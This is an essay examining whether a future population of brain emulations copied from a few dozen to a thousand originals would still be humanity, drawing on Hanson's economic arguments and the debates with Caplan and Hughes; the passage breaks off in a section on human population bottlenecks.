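# Copy clans: would a population copied from a few people still be humanity?

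## What a copy clan is, and what it could mean for humanity to survive

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind as software, using a detailed scan of that person's brain. Nobody has yet done this with a human being, but economists and philosophers have been writing about the consequences for more than thirty years. Much of their writing relies on the fact that anyone who has a program can copy it. If minds could be copied in the same way, a small number of people could become the ancestors of most of the minds in existence.

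The economist Robin Hanson worked through an early case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined a contract lawyer who already runs as software and is told that somebody will pay to make a copy of her. She does not much mind whether the world contains more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and a painting she owns, while the copy would have her memories and legal training but none of those attachments. If she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, she may well agree, and the same reasoning applies to each later offer.

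Suppose the copying continues until there are a million of her. At the moment of copying, each new mind is identical to the one it came from. An hour later, their experiences already differ, as one is marking up a lease and another is looking for somewhere to live. After ten years, all million remember the same childhood and the same bar exam, but each has different memories of the past decade.

### Originals, copies and clans

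Each of these lawyers is an *emulation* (Hanson's word is "em"), a human mind run as software from a detailed scan of a brain. The biological woman whose brain was scanned is the *original*. She may never meet any of them, because to map a brain's individual connections, researchers currently have to preserve it after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

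All the emulations copied from her, directly or through other copies, form a *copy clan*. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a world full of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects outsiders to know each leading clan by a single name, such as "John", and expects clans to act as units in finance, legal liability and politics. A clan bears little resemblance to an ordinary family because it has one ancestor and nobody joins it by birth or marriage, so the only new things its members can pass on are what they learn and live through.

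A copy need not be a duplicate. A mind is a copy because of where it came from, whatever it is like now. Two minds, or two lives, are duplicates if they have the same qualities. The million lawyers will always be copies, but they were duplicates of one another only for an instant.

Some copies, called *spurs*, would be made for a brief task and then ended or retired. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often in jobs that last about an hour of the spur's experienced time. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as something like choosing to forget an afternoon. The reviewer in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, was not persuaded, because each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. The disagreement affects even a simple head count, since a count of a million lawyers might include a million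 full careers, or only a thousand, with spurs making up the rest.

A *saved state* is a stored snapshot of an emulation from which new copies can start. In his 1994 article, Hanson presented these as backups against accidents, and by 2016 he expected emulations to be able to afford one at least every five minutes of experienced time. He also suspects that minds grow inflexible after a few centuries of experience. If so, a clan could retire its older members and start new copies from a younger snapshot. The clan could then be very old while most of its working members remembered only a few years of life after the snapshot they shared.

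### How many clans

In 1994 Hanson wrote that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. He said this would require either that a first scan cost far more than a further copy, or that computers be so cheap that the earliest emulations could run very fast and gain experience before rivals arrived. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. His slides on the subject use a figure of about 300. The *Reason* review describes a population copied from a few hundred to a thousand scanned people, with billions or even trillions of copies in each clan.

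The world has more than eight billion people, so a thousand originals would be about one person in eight million, and forty would be one in two hundred million. The economic case for such concentration rests on competition for work and requires a separate discussion.

The figures in the 1994 passage describe who fills the jobs, and those in the 2016 passage describe who gets the wages. The two might roughly agree, because Hanson also expects all emulations who earn a wage to earn about the same. But a clan's share of wages may differ from its share of living minds, because unpaid copies and retirees are also living minds.

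The numbers are scenario estimates, not measurements or forecasts from data. Hanson explains that he chose the values in his book either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple enough to support further analysis, and he may have chosen a figure as round as 1,000 partly for both reasons. He also lists a much larger number of viable clans among the possible variations on his main scenario. It seems safest to treat the proposals as a range, from a few dozen originals to about a thousand, and to check whether each argument about copy clans holds across the whole range.

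### How close emulation is, and what to assume about it

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

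Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined a roundworm's neural wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly. The team described it as biologically meaningless, since a worm has no legs and the training had produced the walking.

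Emulating a person is still far off. Researchers have complete maps of neural connections only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in that detail by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain. But they derived the wiring from MRI scans, which are much too coarse to show individual synapses, so the simulation doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. According to the Allen Institute's May 2026 overview, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists think they could emulate a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years and that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

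From here on, this report assumes that emulations are conscious and faithful to their originals. Whether either is true is a large question, but we have to set it aside to see what narrow descent does by itself. If emulations felt nothing, most people would think a world populated by them alone a disaster, and it would matter little whether they descended from forty people or from everybody.

### Four meanings of survival

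The *Reason* review suggests that readers will judge Hanson's world by whether emulations seem like "our posterity" or like "alien replacements". Hanson calls them descendants and asks readers to try to see the world as emulations would before disowning them. The question is hard largely because "humanity survives" can mean at least four things, and a population of copies fits some of those meanings better than others.

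Humanity's survival can mean that minds of the human kind continue to exist, ones that remember, worry, get bored and fall in love in roughly the way people do now. This is survival of the kind. It doesn't require a particular kind of body or number of minds, so on the assumption just made, a single emulation would be enough.

Survival by descent requires only that somebody descended from human beings exists. Successors who had changed beyond recognition would count, but a distant alien species that happened to think as people do would not. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives weight to both likeness and origin. She argues that if Earth became uninhabitable but humans or their "relevantly similar successors" did comparably well on other planets, their absence from Earth should not count as an existential catastrophe. But if life on Earth died out,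 the survival of an unrelated civilisation elsewhere would not make up for it. The phrase "relevantly similar" does not settle whether copy clans would qualify. A copied lawyer is extremely similar to one human being, but a trillion copies of her may not be relevantly similar to humanity.

That points to a third meaning, survival of the collective. Humanity in this sense is a varied collection of people and peoples, with their languages, religions, family lines and long-running quarrels, and it survives only if some of that variety continues. People already think this way about smaller groups. When the last speakers of a language raise their children in another one, their community may have ended even if it has many living descendants.

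Survival of value is a different sort of test, because it requires the world to keep most of the value that was possible. A crowded and peaceful future could fail if a far better one had been possible. Some philosophers might also allow a future without any recognisably human minds to pass, provided that its inhabitants had good enough lives.

The lawyer's clan shows how humanity could survive in some of these senses but not others. Suppose that it outcompetes every other clan and that the biological population dwindles over some centuries without violence, until the only people left are a trillion copies of her, most of them comfortable and busy. This would count as survival of the kind and survival by descent, although almost everybody alive today would have no living descendants. Survival of the collective would have failed about as completely as it could without extinction, since all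 trillion people would share one set of parents, one mother tongue and one upbringing. They could study the languages and religions of the dead, but at the start there would be no peoples among them to carry those on. There is no agreed answer on survival of value, because it depends on whether another good life much like the last one adds as much to the world as the last one did.

If the survivors were instead a thousand clans, with originals from every continent, the answers about survival of the kind and survival by descent would not change. But it would no longer be obvious whether humanity had survived as a collective, and the answer about value might change too. Most of the real disagreement about copy clans is over these last two questions.

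In Hanson's own scenario, biological humans continue to live on the margins of the emulation economy, unable to earn wages but growing rich on their investments. In 1994 he advised anyone who did not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". As long as those people remain, so does the old collective, however badly outnumbered. Hanson considers their future harder to predict than that of the emulations, and he notes that instability in the society around them could cut their lives short. Whether the clans would be humanity becomes a pressing question if only the clans are left.

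The established term for the worst answers is "existential catastrophe", which means that an existential risk has come true. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if things went badly, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom gave more than one definition in that paper, and this is the most prominent, as Torres (2015) notes in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*.

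The definition covers more than extinction. In a lecture (IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*), Bostrom distinguished several ways for things to go wrong. A "bang" is the sudden extinction of intelligent life on Earth. In a "crunch", human life continues in some form but permanently loses the chance to develop into the flourishing condition he calls posthumanity. In a "shriek", civilisation reaches a form of posthumanity, but one limited to an extremely narrow band of what was possible.

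A world of a trillion living lawyers cannot be a case of annihilation, because the lawyers are intelligent and come from Earth. If it is an existential catastrophe at all, it is because potential has been lost, and it most resembles a shriek. Much would then depend on whether the loss was permanent. A later generation could recover much of what was missing by starting up the eight billion people who were not copied, but only if those people had been scanned and the lawyers had kept their saved states.

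## Why a few people might supply most of the population

In Hanson's account, a world populated by a few hundred clans could come about without anyone planning it, through ordinary decisions by workers, lenders and employers each looking for a better deal.

### How copying drives wages down

In the 1994 article, Hanson supposes that there is some minimum income at which the emulated contract lawyer would agree to another copy of herself. She keeps agreeing as long as contract lawyers earn more than that. A new copy doesn't need savings, because if wages are high enough, a lender can pay for her hardware, and she can repay the loan from her earnings and still think her life worth living.

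Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so their wage falls close to the lowest that any emulated lawyer will accept. Even if most of them refuse to make copies at that wage, a few willing lawyers can supply the whole market, provided there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages up. In the end there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one woman.

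The same thing can happen in a trade that no emulation has practised. If the wage covers the cost of learning the trade as well as the cost of living, somebody can profitably lend a copy the money to learn it.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described where the wage for each type of job would settle:

wage = h + F/n + m

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, F is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and m is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Today every lawyer has to go through law school, but a clan needs to train only one, and with a million copies each one's share of the training cost is tiny.

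In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of hardware costs by the time emulations of about 1,000 people are competing for jobs. This is a looser claim than the formula might suggest, because if some jobs still paid three or four times hardware costs, workers well short of the best could make a living in them.

### An example with two clans

Small differences in productivity concentrate the population in a few clans. Low wages alone wouldn't do this, since a million poorly paid lawyers could be copies of a million different people.

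Hanson estimated these differences in *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumed that ability at a task follows a normal distribution among ten billion people and used the present spread of wages to convert ability into productivity. On these assumptions, the best person is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best and 5% more than the third. A lawyer's 3% lead makes little difference to her rivals today because she can only serve so many clients, but a million copies of her could take nearly all the clients.

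Suppose that each member of the best lawyer's clan handles 103 contracts a year and each member of the runner-up's clan handles 100. Hardware costs $1,000 a year per worker. Every year, each clan spends $1 million training one mind in the current law and then starts that year's workers as copies of it. The dollar amounts are made up for illustration, while the 3% gap is Hanson's estimate. The cost of handling one contract is the yearly cost of a worker divided by the number of contracts she completes:

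| Copies in each clan | Training cost per copy | Total cost per copy | Best clan's cost per contract | Second clan's cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $19.42 | $20.00 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $1,100 | $10.68 | $11.00 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $1,010 | $9.81 | $10.10 |

If clients pay $15 per contract and each clan has 10,000 copies, both clans make money on every copy, so both expand. By the time each has 100,000 copies, the price has fallen to $10.10 and the second clan only breaks even. The best clan still makes a profit of about $30 a year per copy, so it makes more copies, and the price falls to $10.05. A member of the second clan now brings in $1,005 a year, which covers her hardware but only half of her share of the training cost. Her clan can keep operating through the end of the year, but it would lose money by training another mind for the next one.

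Shrinking doesn't help the second clan, because with only 10,000 copies its costs go back up to $11 per contract. The best clan now has 200,000 copies and costs of $9.76. The second clan drops out, and the best clan can then keep its price just low enough that the second has no reason to return.

The winner can take her advantage as extra pay or free time. Hanson calculated that a 3% lead would give the best workers about 20 more minutes of leisure a day, though he thought this was probably an underestimate. So the lead that decides which of two women has 200,000 living copies might make little difference to the winner's own daily life.

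Different clans would succeed in other trades. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, as a few brands dominate each kind of consumer product. He cites data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, in which a few brands held most of the market in most product categories but no brand held more than 75%. Across the whole economy, he thinks, probably no clan would make up more than a third of the total. Brands are a reasonable comparison because a factory can also make more of whatever sells best, but sales of food and sporting goods are weak evidence for how many kinds of people there would be.

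Familiarity could keep the leading clans in place. Hanson suggests that people might prefer to deal with the few hundred types they have known all their lives, so a newcomer might need to be noticeably better than an established clan to replace it.

### The advantage of going first

The person copied most doesn't have to be the best candidate in the world if she starts early enough. Hanson argued in 1994 that, besides her head start in experience, she could have lower costs than later arrivals, and employers would already know what she could do. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which he thinks would be typical for office workers, would live through about 83 years in a calendar month.

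Hanson thought that delaying emulation would increase the advantage of the earliest emulations. Computers would keep improving while politicians held the technology back, so whoever finally went first could run faster and copy herself more cheaply. He thought that speeding up the technology might therefore produce a more equal result.

This lead might not last, partly for reasons that Hanson himself gives. He observes that people learn most jobs by working alongside others, so an emulation whose colleagues are still biological can't gain much from running a thousand times faster than they do. The inflexibility that he expects in very old minds would also limit the lead. At a thousand times human speed, a pioneer would live through three centuries in less than four months, after which it would have little more to gain from age and a latecomer could begin to catch up. Hanson also expects the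 first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of young people who are better at learning. A commercial advantage may last longer, because a clan that already has clients and a good reputation can spread its training costs over more copies.

### Selection on values

Now suppose the better lawyer insists on an extra $50 a year of computing time for her hobbies, while the runner-up wants nothing that her work doesn't require. With 100,000 copies in each clan, the better lawyer's cost per contract rises from $9.81 to $10.29. The runner-up's is still $10.10, so she gets the work even though she is worse at the job.

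Hanson therefore expects a second kind of selection, which favours people who will accept low wages and "value life even when life is hard". He thinks it could work very quickly, because a copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas parents pass theirs on to children unreliably. Investors would also speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and adaptable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson writes that the values of the few early emulations willing to work for the lowest wages could soon dominate.

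In the long run, Hanson expects selection to favour people who spend money on whatever brings their lineage the best return, including training and useful rest. People who were shy about copying would become a smaller share of the population, while those who copied themselves for company would become numerous for a while and then run short of money. The successful would also need the relaxed attitude to endings that Hanson expects of spurs. A copy might have a small chance of earning a fortune and otherwise run out of money and lose her hardware, and someone who thinks of that as death would turn the opportunity down. A strong wish to raise children would be a handicap, because an adult copy can start work immediately.

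In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that emulations would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, mindful, gritty and low in neuroticism, and to tend to be married, religious and early risers. He based the list on research into which traits correlate with productivity among today's workers. That research describes average tendencies, though, and a trait that helps slightly in today's typical job might matter much more, or not at all, among the few hundred best people in the world.

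### Would employers copy the most docile people?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks this list is far too flattering. In a review of the book on the economics site Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he argued that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience.

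Caplan (2016) also argues that most people, and so most legal systems, would not regard emulations as human. Biological humans would at first control whom they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in, and they would choose out of self-interest. Apart from morality and law, Caplan thinks employers' only reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know what each worker can do. With copying, they could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives and recording what the copies achieved. They could then punish any later copy who did worse. They would have little reason to fear a revolt, since they would have selected for docility. Caplan concludes that most emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He considers this a great outcome for humans because he doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, but it would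 be terrible for the emulations if they were.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*. He notes that personality researchers treat docility as part of passivity, which goes with neuroticism, a lack of openness, and agreeableness. Of these, only agreeableness is linked to higher productivity in most jobs. Historically, owners relied on full control and the threat of pain for work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton, and gave slaves more discretion in complex jobs. Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brains of successful volunteers, who wouldn't expect to become slaves. But he concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

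Hanson's main evidence is the behaviour of the most productive people alive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that those he knows are nothing like robots, and challenges Caplan to name any who are. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had similarly worried that employers would use drugs and mental tweaks to strip emulations of every thought except work. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that people who ignore office relationships often lose out to those who cultivate them.

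In his reply to Hanson, Caplan objected that research on motivation mostly concerns people who are free to quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly while fearing execution. This is a fair objection to Hanson's evidence, but one weapons programme doesn't show that terror would beat other methods across a whole economy. In a comment on Caplan's post, a reader, Peter McCluskey, argued that if a human owner checked on fast emulations once a day, three or four years would pass for them between checks, which is too long for the close supervision that Caplan's scheme requires.

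Hanson's case against the extreme version seems stronger than Caplan's case for it, at least for jobs that depend on judgement and initiative. Hanson accepts a mild version in *Caplan on Age of Em*, where he allows that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and work-obsessed than people today, but he compares this to differences between periods of history. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still readily recognise them as human. But if Caplan were right, even survival of the kind would be in doubt, because most emulations would have so little human personality.

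### What could keep more clans in business

In 1994, Hanson conceded that large families of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, because their members would think too much alike. He thought standardised workers might be an advantage in contract law, since clients would know what they were getting. But a demand for different ways of thinking might not support very many clans. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects work teams to combine people with different thinking styles and employers to copy whole teams at once. A team of ten people from different clans might be very inventive, but a million copies of that team would still come from only ten originals.

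A 3% gap between the leading candidates is enough to eliminate the second if clients care only about price, but other preferences can outweigh a gap that small. In the example, a client who would pay 3% more for a second opinion from a different kind of mind could keep the second clan in business, and so might a firm that worried about depending on a single supplier. The concentration of the population may therefore depend more on how much customers will pay for variety than on how good the best person is.

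Clans might also split. A million copies of one lawyer could form rival firms and undercut each other, perhaps until none could recover the cost of training. Hanson expects competition to remove clans that can't agree internally on wages, leaving room for others. The remaining clans would be unusually united. In the extreme case, they might become what the researcher Carl Shulman calls superorganisms, whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If a clan split and both halves survived, the economy would be more competitive, but the population's ancestry would be no broader because both halves would still descend from the same person.

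The effects of taxes and limits on copying would depend on their design. If a government charged $500 a year for every emulation, then in the example with 100,000 copies per clan, the best clan's costs would rise to $14.66 per contract and the second clan's to $15.10. The gap between them would grow from 29 cents to 44 cents, so a flat tax would shrink the total population while making the second clan's position worse. A tax that rose with the size of the clan could help smaller clans compete. A cap would be more direct. If no original could have more than a million living copies, a population of eight billion emulations would need at least 8,000 originals.

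### Whether regulation could or should stop it

In a book, the bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". They argued about it by email in 2006 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes thought Hanson was recommending an unregulated market. Hanson replied that he had been making a forecast, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse. He had already suggested in 1994 that governments tax emulations and copying rather than ban them, and compensate the people who lost out.

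Hanson illustrated the difficulty of regulating wages with an emulation named John Smith, who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per worker, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. If Smith obeys the law, he pays $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies aren't likely to report him. To catch him, officials might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently. Hanson doubted that any government could raise wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level.

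This example suggests that a badly enforced minimum wage could concentrate the population further in a few clans. An employer whose workers were all copies of himself could break the law most easily, so large and loyal clans would gain an advantage over businesses that hired from several clans.

Hughes answered that people also break tax, safety and traffic laws, and that the remedy is better enforcement. He expected new technology to make enforcement cheaper, leaving voters to decide how much surveillance they would tolerate. Hanson said that a single region without wage controls could undermine the whole system, so regulation would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

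They disagreed more deeply about whether to try. Hughes held that only existing people have rights and that limits on copying would make perfect sense. He also proposed a 50-hour limit on the working week and a rule giving every emulation at least 30% of its computing time for personal enrichment. Rules like these would affect which values are selected. If the law gave both lawyers in the example their $50 of hobby time, the rival could no longer gain anything by giving it up, so the better lawyer would win again, though there would still be only one winner.

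Hanson thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he saw the vast number of lives that strict controls would prevent as a reason against those controls, though not a decisive one. He also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. A clan with a billion poor members might be the poorest group in the world when wealth is measured per person, but one of the richest when it is measured per clan. Hughes admitted this was a serious problem and tentatively suggested a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies.

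### The assumption about artificial intelligence

This assumes that employers will still want to pay for human-like minds when emulations arrive. If an AI system could handle a contract for $2, neither lawyer's clan would find work at $10. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that AI would by then be less than halfway to human ability, so emulated workers would be in high demand for a substantial period. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically said about 5 to 10% of the way to human level. At that rate, the full distance would take two to four centuries.

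AI has moved much faster than that. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models against a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted areas of cognitive ability. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the research firm Forrester judged that OpenAI's newer Astra model met the firm's definition of a barely competent general AI.

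Progress looks less complete on whole paid projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard in 2026, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index came out. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also reports that models struggle with complex real-world tasks. But Hanson's assumption was about the state of AI when emulations arrive, which is probably still decades away. AI has already passed the halfway mark on at least one broad measure, so the assumption now looks false.

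Hanson has a second argument that doesn't depend on it. In a later Overcoming Bias post, he reasons that emulations would run on the same fast-improving hardware as other software, so human minds would no longer be limited to slow and expensive brains. They might then win back many jobs that biological workers had lost to computers. He expects human minds to keep an advantage in some tasks for a long time because mental work is so varied, and he thinks his scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income. He put the chance that his book would be a useful guide at 80%. He was still giving talks on the subject in 2026.

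This argument could hold despite a good deal of AI progress, but it requires human minds to be better value than AI for a substantial share of work several decades from now. Hanson was confident partly because he expected AI to improve gradually, without any one team suddenly producing a system that could do almost everything. But even gradual improvement could make AI as good value as human minds before the first human emulation exists. In that case people might still copy themselves, for company or for safety, but competition for jobs would no longer decide who had the most copies. The number of originals would then depend on who wanted to be an emulation and who was willing to pay for the hardware.

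## The view that a population of copies would be humanity continuing

Hanson accepts that copying would make people more alike. He told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that a workforce of a few hundred types would be "a great reduction of diversity". He still regards those few hundred types as humanity, partly because of what each emulation would be like and partly because of how people normally think about their descendants.

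### Why each copy would be human

Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. If a programmer writes an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, the program will run even if nobody understands how it works. An emulated brain would likewise keep its contents, including "human styles of thinking and arguing and getting mad". The contract lawyer's copies would share her memories, habits of mind and family tree.

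Selection would make some kinds of people far more common than others. Hanson told Fitch that some people would think it terrible if the wrong sort of people won. He replied that "humanity is a pretty wide concept" and that the new economy would emphasise some parts of it over others. He sees this as continuing a long trend. He says people became more docile when they took up farming, and their brains shrank, as the brains of domesticated animals did. Large organisations have since rewarded those who fit in. If we are still human after those changes, more selection of the same kind seems a poor reason to call our successors something else.

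He also suspects that people are biased against copies that exist side by side. Most of us, he says, find a civilisation of 100,000 people that lasts until a trillion have lived noble, but find one that fits a similar total into ten generations crude and selfish. Similarly, people readily accept that they will exist next year, but might feel like rivals of a copy in the next room. If this is only a bias, a million copies of one lawyer living at once are no worse than that lawyer living a million lives in a row. But a world where she lived those lives with nobody else around would also seem a rather limited version of humanity.

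Hanson's argument works well for any single emulation but is weaker for the whole population, as a later exchange with Caplan helps to show. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson quotes Caplan's view that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated. Hanson replied that most of his forecasts hardly depend on how robot-like the dominant personalities are, at least "within the usual human range of variation". The lawyer is well within that range, and presumably so is every other original, but a thousand people can all be within it without covering much of it.

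### The farmer's children

Fitch asked whether emulations could be bound by contract to protect biological humans, perhaps by leaving Earth after a year and a half. Hanson said this wouldn't work and compared the question to one that a farming village might have asked shortly before the industrial revolution. If the villagers had been told that industry and cities were about to take over, they might have asked how to save their "farming children" from being pushed to the margins. Industry did push farmers to the margins, but a villager who didn't think of her children as farmers by nature could hope that they would move to the city and do well there. Hanson thinks people today could hope for the same if they were willing to count emulations among their descendants.

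In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that emulations would seem no more strange to us than we would seem to our ancestors. He expects readers to object that the changes since then were moral progress, but he thinks they came more from people adapting to new conditions, as emulations would also do, than from progress. So anyone who thinks a medieval farmer would have been wrong to disown us needs a reason other than their strangeness to disown emulations.

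The comparison to farming families sending a child to the city is a good answer to the complaint that emulated life would be strange, but it doesn't fit narrow descent nearly as well. Many farming families could send a child, but hardly anybody alive today could found a clan. Even the families who could would find the move harder to accept. Since the first scans would destroy the brain, Hanson imagines companies asking the parents of very young, promising children for permission. Those parents would have to agree to the destruction of their child's brain and trust the emulation to keep in touch. Everybody else would have to accept other people's descendants in place of their own, and whether a selected few could represent them is a separate dispute.

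### Seeing the emulations' world from inside

Hanson ends his book by comparing readers to parents. Parents may disown children whose values they cannot bear, he says, but they should first try hard to see things as the children do. In a passage Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson advises readers who dislike the emulations' world to learn what its residents enjoy and take pride in, and to "listen to their criticisms of your era and values". He allows that some readers may still be right, by their own core values, to reject that world.

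This is good advice partly because outsiders can easily misread the world in the book. The emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or pain, even on "subsistence wages", and they spend their free time in luxurious virtual surroundings. Hanson also expects a million copied lawyers to care about the small differences between them, much as people in a row of matching houses do, though an outsider might see the lawyers as identical.

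Alexander accepts much of this. He agrees that our traditionalist ancestors would have been horrified by the present. He also finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where selection has produced people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. But he thinks a person can know her values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still make great sacrifices to defend them. He adds that people who say they welcome whatever values the future brings tend to imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own.

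The residents' opinion should count for a lot in judging whether their lives are good, since they are the ones living them. But it is a poor guide to whether anything important has been lost, because almost any process that selects for contentment will produce people who are glad it happened. If employers copy the people who least mind giving up children, leisure or the company of strangers, few of the residents will miss those things.

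### Hanson's ranking and Caplan's reply

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib (2016) to rate three situations from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. They were Earth as it currently exists, the age of emulations as the book describes it, and the same age if it ended in human extinction within one calendar year. Hanson first objected that his personal values had nothing to do with the quality of his forecasts. He then took the questions to be about the total value of the future, from the worst case to the best, and gave these ratings:

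| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the emulation stage, with a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

On this scale, reaching the emulation stage adds three points and the extinction of biological humans subtracts a tenth of a point. Hanson would therefore much rather have emulations without biological humans than biological humans without emulations. This is roughly what one would expect from someone who thinks emulations are humanity continuing.

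Part of the gap between 2 and 5 may reflect Hanson's predictions rather than his values. He rates the emulation stage higher because it offers a decent chance of going further, while the first future ends in natural extinction. Someone with the same values who expected biological humans to flourish for a billion years without AI might rate the first future much higher. The 4.9 is a clearer sign of his values, because the emulations continue in both of the futures being compared.

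In a reply on Econlib (2016), Caplan accused Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". He wrote that he wasn't worried that robots would wipe out humanity, but that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and even "an infinite population of ems" would not mitigate it. He was also sure that Hanson would in practice be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knows.

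Hanson replied in the comments that a tenth of a point is a "HUGE harm" if the future has enormous value. He also accused Caplan of thinking that only creatures made of the right kind of atoms can be conscious or matter morally. The accusation was close to accurate, because Caplan does doubt that emulations would be conscious. In a broader review of the book on Econlib, he had complained that Hanson tacitly assumes throughout that they are as human as anyone else. Caplan is right that no number of emulations could make up for the loss of humanity if they feel nothing, but if they are conscious, as assumed here, he needs another reason for that conclusion.

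Caplan's third question combines the end of biological humanity with the death of every biological person within a year. Someone could be certain that emulations were humanity continuing and still think those deaths the worst event in history, just as a plague that killed nine people in ten would be a horror even though humanity survived it. Caplan doesn't separate this objection from his doubts about consciousness. The case would be different if the biological population shrank over centuries because people chose to have fewer children, but neither man rated that scenario.

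They didn't discuss the number of originals either. Caplan asked about the age of emulations as the book describes it, where about a thousand clans dominate, but Hanson didn't indicate how much that affected his rating. A reader, Jared, came closer to separating the two issues by asking how terrible it would be to wake up and find everyone in the world running on computers, with unchanged minds and cheap robot bodies. That world has eight billion originals. A person could find it acceptable and still object to a world with only a thousand originals, so the ranking shows that Hanson accepts emulations as successors but not how much he would value having more kinds of them.

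### Have humans already descended from a few?

Fitch himself brought up narrow descent in the interview. He found something "fascistic-seeming" in trillions of emulations emerging from a few dozen people, but conceded that billions of humans had already come from a select few ancestors. Biologists call this narrowing of ancestry a population bottleneck. If species regularly survive bottlenecks, a small number of originals can't by itself mean the end of humanity.

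Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) give the most dramatic human example in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. They analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new statistical method called FitCoal and inferred that the population of human ancestors had shrunk to about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. According to The New York Times (2023), there had been about 98,000 breeding individuals before that. These figures are effective population sizes, meaning the sizes of idealised populations that would leave the same genetic traces, so more people may have been alive.

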